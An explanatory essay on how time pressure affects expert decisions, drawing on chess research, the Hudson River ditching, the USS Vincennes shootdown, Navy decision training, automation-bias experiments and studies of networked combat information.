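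Hard positions could explain the fall, so the three economists controlled for how many continuations the engine had to search, how far the best move was ahead of the second best, and how much time the player had left. These controls reduced the fall to 1.6 points per minute.

The journal version, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 and has the same main result. Silicon Canals reports that it covers more than 215,000 moves, because the team added rapid and blitz games, and that quick moves were better at all three speeds of play.

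These players chose how long to think, whereas the organisers at Wijk aan Zee imposed the clock on the grandmasters. An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a player has these chances of finding the best move:

| Position | After 10 seconds | After 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Feels clear | 90% | 95% |
| Feels unclear | 40% | 60% |

The player faces equal numbers of positions that feel clear and positions that don't, and moves after 10 seconds in the first kind and five minutes in the second. The quick moves are right 90% of the time and the slow ones 60%, because the slow decisions were the harder ones, as with the officer's ambiguous tracks. The extra time still helps. If an organiser makes the player move within 10 seconds every time, overall accuracy falls from 75% to 65%.

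Sunde and colleagues explain their result with a version of the drift-diffusion model. Extra thinking adds information, which should improve moves, but players stop early when the answer is clear to them. Across all the moves, the second effect outweighs the first.

An engine can measure how complicated a position is, but not how hard a particular player finds it. One grandmaster may have studied a similar position the week before, while another may never have seen one. This is why long thought can still be linked to weaker moves after the adjustments for difficulty. AlphaGalileo's press release, *Complex decisions*, is subtitled "The faster the better", but in it Sunde explains that a long think may mean the player finds the problem harder.

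Comparisons of players in identical positions support this explanation. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) extracted 24.6 million decisions in endings with six pieces or fewer from about 200 million online chess games. Computers have solved these endings completely, so a blunder can be defined exactly as a move that turns a forced win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The analysis of time used games in which each player had three minutes in total. Blunders rose sharply as the clock approached zero but changed little when a player had more than about ten seconds left. Yet players who spent longer on a move blundered more, even compared with others facing exactly the same position. Because the position was the same, it cannot explain the difference, but differences in what the players knew about it can.

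In a separate part of their study, Vidulich and Tsang examined 11 world championship matches among seven champions, who had 150 minutes for their first 40 moves. Moves that took less than a minute were generally better than slower ones, except in moves 36 to 40, just before the time limit, when quick moves became much worse. Quick moves were also worse whenever a player had five minutes or less before the limit. Slow moves contained more errors overall, but smaller ones, while errors in quick moves tended to lose more than a pawn. The researchers could not tell how much the players had worked out during their opponents' turns, so players may have thought for several minutes about some moves that look intuitive.

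Sunde and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of time left on the clock by comparing moves that had taken equally long. Each extra minute left went with a 0.06-percentage-point higher chance of finding the best move, or about two points for half an hour. This comparison can mix the effect of the clock with differences in difficulty, so it doesn't show how much an extra half hour would help. A player with ten minutes left who spends five of them on one move probably finds it exceptionally difficult, whereas a player with an hour left may spend five minutes on a fairly ordinary problem. The Wijk aan Zee games are better evidence on imposed time limits, because the organisers set the clock and the opponents were the same.

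*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) also tries to isolate the effect of time pressure, using a computer model that imitates human moves and takes the time on the clock into account. On 183,426 positions from real games in which players were short of time, the model reportedly blundered as often as the humans had. When the researchers changed the model's clock input to show plenty of time, its blunder rate on the same positions fell to 9.0%. However, the model learned from ordinary games, so it may also have picked up other differences between hurried and unhurried players.

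### Who gains most from extra time

In two studies, extra time helped stronger chess players more than weaker ones, the opposite of what we would expect if experts relied almost entirely on recognition. *Complexity and Choice* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022) examined about 227 million online endgame moves by nearly a quarter of a million experienced players. It counted a mistake whenever a player had a winning move available and chose one that didn't win. With more time, the mistake rate fell more for players with master titles than for untitled players. Anderson and colleagues likewise found that extra time brought a larger proportional improvement to higher-rated players.

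Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, found that extra time helped weaker players more than stronger ones. They studied two positions that came up thousands of times online. In one, looking ahead doesn't change the best move, and players chose no better moves with longer time limits. In the other, the move that looks best at first is wrong, and looking ahead raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Longer limits improved play in that position, but stronger players improved less because they already played well under the tightest limit.

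These findings are compatible if extra time helps most when a problem is just beyond what a person can see at a glance. Experts see more at a glance than novices, so extra time would help them most on harder problems. The two positions may have been too easy to challenge strong players. The players had also chosen their own time limits, so people in slow and fast games may have differed in other ways.

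Salant and Spenkuch's data also bear on whether people compare options at all. They measured a winning move's complexity by how long the win would take against the best defence. When players had several winning moves, they chose the simpler ones more often. Salant and Spenkuch show mathematically that this pattern fits a person who examines moves one by one and takes the first that seems good enough, but not a person who roughly estimates the value of every move and picks the highest. The journal version, *Complexity and Satisficing* (2026), presents this as a rejection of the second account. This is valuable support for Klein's view that people consider options one at a time, because it comes from recorded choices rather than memories. But the model has players examine moves in random order, whereas Klein's central claim is that experience brings a good option to mind first.

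### When quick judgment deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, worked with Klein for several years to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they reported that they mostly agreed. Both thought of skilled intuition as recognition, and they gave two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice in it, with feedback quick and clear enough to learn from.

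They warned that confidence is no substitute for these conditions, because people can feel equally sure of a judgment that rests on no real regularity. They also noted that a professional may have skilled intuition for some parts of a job and not for others. Real expertise also doesn't completely protect people from wrong advice, including a machine's.

Chess meets both conditions almost perfectly, yet grandmasters still play worse in blitz than in slower games. The conditions therefore indicate when a quick judgment is likely to be good, but not whether more time would improve it.

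Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well. Fire follows physical laws, smoke and heat indicate where it is, and a commander usually sees within minutes whether the water is working. But some feedback is missing. A commander who pulls a crew out of a building that stays standing may never learn whether it was close to collapse. Regularities can also change. Synthetic furniture burns faster than older materials, so a commander's sense of how long a room will stay safe may be out of date.

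Routine flying gives pilots very good conditions for learning to decide well quickly. An aircraft responds to the controls in a consistent way, and pilots find out on every approach whether they judged their height and speed correctly. Unusual failures are different, because most pilots never experience one outside a simulator. Vidulich and Tsang cite an analysis by Clewley and Nixon of Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The pilots had 26,000 flight hours between them but did not recognise that their approach was outside the safety limits. Clewley and Nixon suggest that too much experience of typical events can leave pilots poorly prepared for untypical ones.

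An air-defence officer's judgment of an attack meets the conditions least well. Most officers see very few real attacks, and an attacker may imitate a harmless aircraft. Officers often don't find out whether they were right, because an unidentified aircraft that turns away could have been a lost civilian or a hostile pilot testing the ship's reactions. Exercises provide practice and clear answers, but officers learn the patterns the designers chose. An officer who has watched thousands of airliners climb along a commercial route has good reason to trust a quick identification of one, but a quick identification of an attacker needs more checking, especially as the officers Liebhaber and Feher describe tended to interpret conflicting evidence to fit their first guess.

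### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 struck a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet, shortly after take-off from New York's LaGuardia airport, and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River around three and a half minutes later. In its 2010 report, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, reconstructed his decisions from the cockpit recording, radio calls and interviews.

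Sullenberger took over the controls from the first officer about 12 seconds after the bird strike. Ten seconds later he told air-traffic control that he was turning back towards LaGuardia. When the controller offered him a runway there, about a minute after the strike, he said he couldn't reach it and might end up in the river. He then asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey. The controller arranged a runway, but by then Sullenberger had judged that he couldn't reach that either. About two and a quarter minutes after the strike, he said they were going to be in the Hudson.

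He seems to have considered the options much as Klein's model describes, taking them one at a time and rejecting those he couldn't imagine working. The recording is stronger evidence of this than a commander's memory of a fire, because it preserves the order and timing of what he said. But it can't show everything he thought, and he may have had the river in mind from the start. He later told investigators that turning back would have been irrevocable. If he had fallen short, he would have come down in a densely populated area with no other option left.

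Investigators used an Airbus simulator to find out whether he could have reached a runway. They obtained 15 usable runs in which pilots turned towards an airport immediately after losing thrust:

| Destination | Runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

In one further run, an attempt to return to LaGuardia's runway 13 failed after the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back. The delay allowed for the time a real crew would need to understand what had happened and decide what to do.

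A single delayed run can't give a probability, but the reason it failed is simple. An aircraft without thrust keeps losing height, and this one was also flying away from the runway. The pilots who turned immediately knew beforehand what would fail and where they were going, which no real crew could have known, yet they reached a runway in only 53% of the runs. The investigators concluded that ditching in the river gave the people on board the best chance of survival.

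Sullenberger had 19,663 flight hours but had never lost both engines in an airliner. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, he had no special reason to trust his intuition about double engine failures. But his experience was relevant to the critical question of whether the aircraft could glide to a runway, because pilots judge height, speed and distance on every approach they fly.

Sullenberger also started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, almost immediately. This kept the aircraft's electrical power and full flight-control protections available. The step came much later in the official checklist, which Airbus had designed for a failure of both engines at cruising altitude, where a crew would have far more time. The pilots completed only about a third of that checklist before they reached the water.

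The shortage of time did affect his flying. He flew slower than he intended, which the investigators attributed partly to stress and workload. The aircraft hit the water descending more than three times as fast as its designers had assumed for a ditching. The impact tore open the underside of the rear fuselage and let water into the cabin, but all 155 people on board survived.

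## Training people to decide against the clock

Unlike Captain Sullenberger, who could read his aircraft's height from his instruments, Captain Will Rogers of the cruiser USS Vincennes depended on his crew to tell him how high an approaching aircraft was flying. On 3 July 1988 they got it wrong, and his ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy then funded a large body of research on how to train people for decisions like Rogers's.

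### What happened aboard the USS Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation. His report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), reconstructs the events from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Only 7 minutes and 8 seconds passed between the first radar detection and the missile strike. Rogers learned of a possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire and spent much of that time on a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that loose gear fell in the control room.

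The first mistake was misidentifying the aircraft. An operator used a device that picks up the identification codes aircraft transmit. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport Iran's air force also used, but for almost 90 seconds the device kept receiving signals from the area around the airport while the airliner flew away. It picked up a military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14 fighter, and a colleague put that label on the shared screen. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

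The second mistake was about the airliner's altitude. The ship's system showed the airliner climbing the whole way, and the reports Rogers received were correct until the plane was about 15 nautical miles away. A petty officer then began to report that it was descending, and several others later remembered a descent too.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's data | What one crew member later recalled |
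|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | The aircraft had started to descend |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 feet | Hearing that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but only as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. So at least some of these memories probably mix up two moments. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially told the public, wrongly, that the aircraft had been diving.

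The correct altitude was available in the control room the whole time, but only as a number on individual consoles. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers shared could not show live altitude. Rogers did not normally read his own console, because he thought his operators were better at it. He relied on his senior air-warfare officer. That officer had the altitude in front of him but passed on the petty officer's increasingly frantic reports without checking, and testified that he "had no reason to doubt them."

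No one knows for certain why the petty officer reported a descent. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that he was sure a fighter was attacking and unconsciously made the data fit. Liebhaber and Feher later saw a similar tendency in other air-defence personnel. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that he read out the distance, which was falling, and listeners took it for altitude. Crews need practice in questioning their own assessments if scenario fulfilment was the cause, but a fixed wording for reports might have been enough if listeners simply misunderstood him.

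The reviewers of the report disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe thought it probably hadn't decided the outcome, since an attacker could have struck from the true altitude and the aircraft had answered none of the ship's warnings. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty himself thought Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the system's data. The captain of the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, but it was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gun battle.

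Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and study the effects of stress on crews. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing of operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

The Navy's research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), began in 1990. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) compares several approaches the programme's psychologists tried. Crews can practise basic tasks until these take little attention. They can also learn to recognise more kinds of situation, to get information to the right person sooner, or to examine their own conclusions when a situation is unfamiliar.

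Stress exposure training is meant to address the problem that skills people learn in a quiet classroom may fail in a noisy control room. Driskell and Johnston's *Stress Exposure Training* divides it into three phases. Trainees first learn what the stressful situation will be like, how they may feel and which mistakes people tend to make. They then learn specific skills, such as deciding which of several tasks to drop. Finally, they practise under stress that rises in steps towards realistic levels. The gradual increase matters because, according to research that Driskell and Johnston cite, such training works only if trainees experience some success. If the first exercise overwhelms trainees, they may mainly learn that the task is impossible.

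In a 1996 experiment on the first phase, Inzana, Driskell and colleagues had 92 Navy personnel make decisions in a simulated naval task, under normal or high stress. Half of them first received a briefing on what to expect. Under high stress, the briefed participants made fewer errors, felt less anxious and were more confident than those who had not been briefed. A short briefing takes little time, so even a small benefit would justify it.

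Johnston, Driskell and Salas (1997) ran another experiment to test what to teach in the second phase. They trained some Navy volunteers to go through all the information in a systematic order, and others to scan quickly for whatever they needed. The quick scanners did better, with and without added stress. This fits Payne and colleagues' finding that thorough methods do badly when time runs out before people can finish them. The result also shows that a trainer can do harm by teaching the method that looks most careful.

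The best estimate of the benefit comes from a 1996 review by Saunders, Driskell, Johnston and Salas. They pooled 37 studies, with 1,837 participants, of stress inoculation training, the clinical method on which the Navy's version is based. The correlation between training and performance was about 0.30. If trained and untrained groups are equal in size, this means the average trained person does better than about 73% of untrained people. The effect on performance anxiety was larger, with a correlation of about 0.51, so feeling calmer is not a reliable measure of how much better someone will decide. Many of the studies dealt with problems such as exam nerves, so the estimate may not hold for warship crews.

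Team training within TADMUS more directly addressed problems like the way reports reached Rogers, which stress training for individuals would not have fixed. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught teams to recognise signs of overload in one another and to send important information before anyone asked for it. Team leaders also gave short, regular situation summaries so that members could tell what others needed. In their 1999 report, trained teams improved and did better than a control group. A 2008 review by Salas and colleagues, covering 2,650 teams of many kinds, found that team training had moderate benefits.

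Volunteering more information can also spread an error. The petty officer on the Vincennes was already volunteering reports at every opportunity, because he feared that the officers would forget about the aircraft. No one else checked his reports against the console. Crowe recommended that a senior air-warfare officer confirm or reject important reports, particularly those that change the tactical picture just before the captain has to fire.

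### When to stop and think again

Cohen and colleagues developed critical-thinking training for officers who must judge an approaching aircraft's intentions. They drew on interviews with naval officers about nine real incidents. In their model, an experienced officer first recognises a situation and then looks for three kinds of weakness in that judgment:

- It may be incomplete, for instance if the evidence shows that an aircraft is military but not whether it is hostile.
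- The evidence may conflict, as when an aircraft heads for the ship but flies slowly.
- It may depend on a doubtful assumption. A turn towards the ship looks hostile only if the aircraft is close enough to have detected the ship.

The officer can respond by collecting more data, recalling something relevant or changing an assumption. Because this takes time, the officer also needs a way to decide whether to think further, which Cohen and colleagues call a quick test. The officer should think further if the delay is acceptable, the situation is uncertain or unfamiliar, and a mistake would have serious consequences. Otherwise, the officer should act on their current judgment.

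On the Vincennes, the situation was uncertain and a mistake would clearly have had serious consequences. The acceptable delay shrank as the aircraft closed at five to six miles a minute, but a glance at an altitude reading takes only a second or two. Under the quick test, checking the altitude would therefore have been justified almost until the end, even after there was no time to investigate other possibilities.

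Cohen and colleagues tested the training on active-duty officers at two Navy facilities. Trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and considered more alternative explanations, but these changes in thinking matter only if their decisions also improve. Such training could make people hesitate, but in a later experiment with army officers, *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues found that it neither reduced the officers' confidence in their evaluations nor made them oversensitive to information.

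*The effects of critical thinking instruction on training complex decision making* reports two field studies that provide better evidence on decisions. All participants did the same exercises, but only half received critical thinking instruction, so extra practice cannot explain the results. In the first study, which used simplified exercises, the instructed group made better decisions during training and in the test afterwards. In the second, which used realistic exercises, the benefit appeared mainly on problems that differed from those in training.

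### Deciding before the clock starts

Sometimes the best way to prepare for a decision that must be made in seconds is to make most of it in advance. Airline pilots do this with V1, the take-off decision speed. It is the highest speed at which they can take the first action to stop and still come to rest within the distance available, and the lowest at which they can continue after an engine failure and climb away safely. Before departure, pilots calculate V1 from the aircraft's weight, the runway, the weather and other conditions. Once the aircraft passes V1, they continue the take-off, and many captains take their hand off the thrust levers to avoid stopping by reflex.

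An invented example shows why pilots don't reconsider the decision on the runway. Suppose V1 is 140 knots, or 72 metres a second, and the runway is just long enough to stop from that speed. The aircraft gains 2 metres a second of speed every second while accelerating and loses 3 while braking. Pilots who brake at V1 need another 864 metres to stop. If they hesitate for two seconds, the aircraft covers 148 metres and reaches 76 metres a second, from which it needs 963 metres to stop. The runway is now 247 metres too short, and the aircraft will run off the end at about 75 knots.

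Before the aircraft reaches V1, pilots still have to recognise a problem and decide whether it justifies stopping. Airlines simplify this decision by having pilots stop for almost any warning at low speed. Above about 80 or 100 knots, pilots stop only for a short list of problems, such as a fire, an engine failure or clear signs that the aircraft cannot fly. They are then mostly left with recognising the problem, which experienced people do well in a hurry.

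Pilots still break the rule. The Takeoff Safety Training Aid, published by the Federal Aviation Administration in the early 1990s, examined 74 cases in which airliners ran off the runway after a rejected take-off. In more than half, the pilots had started to stop after V1. The sample included only cases that went wrong, so it can't establish how often pilots ignore V1, but it does show that pilots need simulator practice in applying a calculated limit.

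A limit set in advance is also only as good as the information people apply it to. Rogers told his superior that he would fire when the supposed F-14 came within 20 miles unless it turned away. When it reached 20 miles, he held back because the ship had detected no fighter radar. This was a sensible reason to doubt the identification, but while he waited, he received false reports that the aircraft was descending.

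Military planners have tried to save time by producing fewer plans. In the standard US Army process, a staff develops several courses of action (candidate plans for who does what, when and with which means), compares them and recommends one. John Schmitt, a former Marine officer, and Gary Klein argued in 1999 that experienced planners seldom work like this. In their Recognition Planning Model, the commander thinks of one promising course of action early. The staff works out its details, tests it against likely enemy responses and replaces it only if it fails.

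Klein, Schmitt and colleagues described a trial of the method at Fort Leavenworth in a 2004 article in *Military Review*. The officers found the method workable, and the team expected it to speed up planning. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with groups using the standard process. Peter Thunholm of the Swedish National Defence College compared the standard process with his own method, Planning Under Time Pressure, which also develops a single main plan. Groups of officers produced division-level plans of roughly equal quality with either method, though the single-plan groups were somewhat bolder. The Swedish army later adopted a version of Thunholm's method.

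Equal quality favors the method that needs less staff work. But that method depends on the commander's first idea being sound, and commanders get few chances to learn from real battles, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition are hard to meet. If the idea is poor, the staff may use the saved hours to refine it. Testing the plan against an enemy who has a reason to defeat it is therefore the most important step to keep.

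Tactical decision games give officers more practice at coming up with that first idea. Players read a short description of a hypothetical situation and decide what to do, often within minutes. *Using Tactical Decision Games* (2025) notes that full military exercises take so much time and effort that individuals get few repetitions. Games can provide many more. Players learn most if someone challenges their reasoning afterwards, because no real enemy shows them whether their decision would have worked.

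### Letting people see an aid fail

A person who has only practised with a decision aid that works may learn to use it quickly without learning to check it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared warning people that an aid can be wrong with letting them experience its failures. Twenty-four engineering students used a simulated life-support system in which an aid diagnosed faults. Some were only told that the aid could fail, while others saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The students who had seen failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

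When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, five of the students (21%) followed it. That is too few people to show whether seeing failures prevents such errors as well as making people check more. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. It used the same kind of simulation, with an aid that proposed a diagnosis and carried out the repair if the student agreed. Students could check the diagnosis by opening the relevant system readings. Half of them met a wrong diagnosis at the start. All of them then had either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table gives the number who accepted that last diagnosis.

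| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early failure seems to have cut errors by about three-quarters. There were only 11 errors in total, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students significantly more likely to accept the wrong one, which the researchers had not expected.

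Among the students who had the longer session, trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as trust returned. They looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure, and did not spend measurably more time checking. This suggests that trainers can improve checking without permanently putting people off a good aid. However, checking alone is not enough, since nearly half of the students who made the error had opened every necessary reading. Making the error despite checking is one form of automation bias.

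Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied how general knowledge about AI, rather than experience with a particular aid, relates to reliance on AI advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants answered, saw advice from a human or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least AI background were slightly inclined to distrust the AI. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

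This pattern is a reason for caution about short introductory courses, which could move people from too little reliance to too much. But Horowitz and Kahn did not train anyone; they measured the knowledge people already had. People who know a lot about AI may also differ in other ways, such as education or confidence. The participants were members of the public, whereas an air-defence officer may know a great deal about aircraft despite knowing little about AI.

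### Transfer to situations outside the training

Trainers can't rehearse every emergency, so they need to know whether people can use what they learned in new conditions. The evidence on stress training is fairly encouraging. In *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, Driskell, Johnston and Salas trained people to cope with one kind of stress on one task. The benefits remained when the researchers changed either the source of stress or the task.

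Flying a real aircraft is a harder test of stress training than flying a simulator. In *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight* (2011), 30 people who had never flown learned basic flying skills in a simulator. Half of them, chosen at random, also practised coping with stress during the lessons. All 30 then flew a real aircraft under stressful conditions, and the stress-trained group performed better. They were all beginners, and experienced pilots may gain less from the training.

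Rules prepared in advance transfer less well because they depend on assumptions about the situation. V1 is no help to a pilot whose engines both fail at 2,800 feet, and the checklist Sullenberger's crew had for that failure was written for cruising altitude. The critical-thinking studies suggest that teaching people to question their assessments can help with unfamiliar problems. But they also need knowledge of the field, since an officer who doesn't know how airliners normally climb cannot notice that a suspected attacker is climbing like one.

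Seeing one aid fail may not make people careful with every aid. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, the early and late failures came from the same aid, in the same simulation, within a single session. An operator who has learned to check a fault diagnosis against oxygen readings may not know which readings would expose an error in a threat rating or a flight plan. When a new version of an aid makes different mistakes, operators may need to see some of them before they can check it well.

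## What faster and fuller information does

Besides training operators before they face a deadline, armed forces have spent heavily on giving them more information and getting it to them sooner. Fighter pilots with a digital data link shot down far more opponents for each aircraft they lost than pilots without one. But people in simulated command posts have often done no better with more information, and have sometimes done worse.

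### What a report is worth

A report improves a decision only if it can change what the person does, arrives before the person has to act, and takes less time and attention than it saves. In an invented example, a convoy commander can take a long road or a short one. Taking the long road loses 20 points through fuel use and delay. Taking the short road loses none if it is clear and 100 if it has mines. According to a first report, the chance of mines is 30%, so the short road loses 30 points on average and the commander should take the long one.

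A drone can provide a second report that is right 90% of the time, whether or not there are mines. There is a 34% chance that it will report mines, in which case the commander takes the long road. There is a 66% chance that it will report a clear road. The chance of mines is then only 4.5%, so the short road costs 4.5 points on average. With the drone's report, the commander's expected cost is

0.34 × 20 + 0.66 × 4.5 ≈ 9.8 points

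The report is worth about 10 points, the difference between this loss and the 20 points the commander would otherwise lose. If the convoy has already passed the fork and can't turn round, the report is worth nothing. If the commander has to wait at the fork for the report and loses one point per minute, it is worth waiting up to about ten minutes.

An early report can also be worthless. Suppose the first report had put the chance of mines at 2%. If the drone then reported mines, the chance would rise only to 15.5%, because most such warnings would be false alarms. The commander would then lose 15.5 points on average by taking the short road, which is still less than 20. The commander would therefore take the short road whatever the drone reported, and would have no reason to wait for the report or read it. Reading it would also keep a commander responsible for four convoys from looking after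 the other three.

### Fighter pilots with a shared picture

In the mid-1990s the US Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot the aircraft that other connected aircraft have detected. RAND, an American research institute, analysed the results in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005). Pilots flew more than 12,000 training sorties in engagements that ranged from two against two to eight against sixteen. An AWACS radar aircraft supported the F-15s in both groups, and their opponents had only voice radio.

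| | Opponents shot down per F-15 lost, voice only | With Link 16 | F-15s lost per 100 opponents, voice only | With Link 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 32 | 12 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 28 | 11 |

The kill ratio was about 2.6 times as high with the link, both by day and by night.

With voice radio, an AWACS controller could read out the positions of about three aircraft every ten seconds. In an engagement with nine aircraft, a full update would take 30 seconds, and a jet flying at 300 metres a second covers nine kilometres in that time. Pilots had to listen to two channels, turn each description into a position and a speed, and remember the result while the next description came in. Link 16 could carry 128 aircraft reports a second and showed the aircraft on a cockpit display. Pilots got much more information and had to do less work to use it. The information was also in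 front of the person who had to decide, unlike the altitude readings aboard the USS Vincennes.

Pilots told RAND that they used the better picture and the time it saved in four ways. They chose targets sooner, so they could make more attacks before running low on fuel. Wingmen, who normally guard the leader, could attack as well. Pilots could approach from a good position before either side's radar could detect the other. One pilot could also chase an opponent towards colleagues waiting with their radars off.

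Given the number of sorties and the size of the difference, this is strong evidence that the link helped pilots win, but weaker evidence that they made better decisions. RAND had no data on individual decisions or how long they took, and relied on formal interviews with two pilots and discussions with four others. Its scores for decision quality, 0.2 with voice and 1.0 with the link, come from a model of one engagement and reflect whether pilots would have known enough to use the four tactics, not what any pilot decided. Sending the wingman to attack also doubles the number of attackers, which could raise the kill ratio even without better judgment.

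RAND describes the two groups' aircraft, training and doctrine as similar. However, the sorties were part of regular pilot training, and the tactics changed along with the information. Also, only one side had the link, so the results don't show what would happen if both sides had it.

### The Stryker brigade

A companion RAND study, also led by Daniel Gonzales and published in 2005, looked at ground combat. It compared a Stryker brigade, whose soldiers travel in armoured vehicles connected by a digital network, with a light infantry brigade that relied mainly on voice radio. The comparison used training attacks on a mock town in Louisiana.

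RAND rated the quality of soldiers' information at about 10% in the light infantry brigade and 80% in the Stryker brigade. The light infantry commander needed a day or more to make a key decision, while the Stryker commander needed about three hours. The light infantry lost about ten soldiers for each enemy casualty, and the Stryker brigade lost about one.

These differences are even larger than those in the air-combat study, but it is much harder to tell how much information contributed to them. The Stryker soldiers also had fast armoured vehicles, more reconnaissance troops, their own drones and a different organisation. Armour alone could account for part of the fall in casualties. The faster decision is more plausibly a result of the network, although a staff with more scouts would have known more even without it.

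The network was less dependable in war. Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005) reports that Army analysts studied a Stryker brigade in Mosul, Iraq, and found that the computers that showed soldiers the battlefield and carried their messages were too slow and often locked up. This happened especially when large units were moving fast at the same time, which is when positions change most quickly and soldiers most need an up-to-date picture.

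### Fighting a fire with late reports

Laboratory experiments can vary how quickly information arrives while keeping everything else the same. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer did this with a computer simulation in which participants played a fire chief, watching a forest fire on a map and sending out crews to save both the forest and their own base. In an experiment that Brehmer and Robert Allard published in 1991, participants who received the crews' reports late controlled the fire considerably less well than those who received them at once.

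Participants could have compensated for late reports by letting crews decide when to start fighting a fire, since the crews could see it without delay. But participants who received late reports did not delegate more.

A delay does so much harm because the fire keeps growing after the report is made. Suppose a circular fire's radius grows by 5 metres a minute, and a four-minute-old report gives the radius as 50 metres. The chief sends enough crews to cover an edge of 314 metres, but the radius is now 70 metres and the edge is 440 metres, so more than a quarter of it keeps burning. If the chief knows how old the report is and how fast the fire spreads, he or she can work this out and send more crews. A chief who is unaware of the delay may conclude that the crews are slow and reassign them just as they are getting the fire under control.

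Another kind of delay comes between an order and its effect, and faster reports do not remove it. John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied this in 1989 with a game in which players run a beer supply chain and wait several weeks of game time for each delivery. Their costs averaged about ten times those of a good ordering rule. Players tended to forget what they had already ordered, so they kept ordering more and ended up with far too much. A fire chief can make the same mistake by sending extra crews to a fire because the first ones haven't arrived yet, leaving none for the next fire.

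People in such tasks need to understand how the system behaves as well as see its current state. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, participants managed simulated software projects. Earlier studies had found that telling people the results of their decisions did not improve performance in tasks like this. Participants given cognitive feedback, which is information about how the parts of a task affect one another, did best. Those given feedforward, or guidance in advance, came second. For a fire chief, cognitive feedback would be a display of how wind changes the speed at which a fire spreads, or how long crews take to travel.

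### When extra information doesn't help

In the fire experiment, prompt reports replaced late ones, but command posts more often receive additional reports. Marusich and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of additional information in *Effects of Information Availability on Command-and-Control Decision Making*. In their first experiment, individuals did a simulated command task with different amounts of information. In the second, pairs of people with different roles did a similar task, and the researchers also varied what they told the pairs about each source's reliability.

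More information did not improve performance in either experiment, even though all of it was relevant to the task. In the second, it also made people trust their partners less and rate their own understanding of the situation lower. Wrong information about the reliability of sources made performance worse. People's ratings may not match their real understanding, and not finding an improvement doesn't prove there was none. But the experiments count against the assumption that accurate, relevant information will help just because people have it.

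One likely reason is that reading takes time. In a hypothetical case, an officer has 60 seconds to decide and needs 10 seconds to read each message. If five messages arrive and one of them would change the decision, the officer has time to read them all. If 15 more arrive and the messages are in no useful order, the officer can read only six of the 20 and has a 30% chance of seeing the one that matters. The extra messages may all be true and relevant to the mission, but they do harm because reading them takes time from the same minute.

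Link 16 avoided this problem by replacing most of the listening and mental arithmetic with a picture. If the controller had instead read out 20 aircraft positions on the radio when there was time for three, pilots would have had the same problem as the officer.

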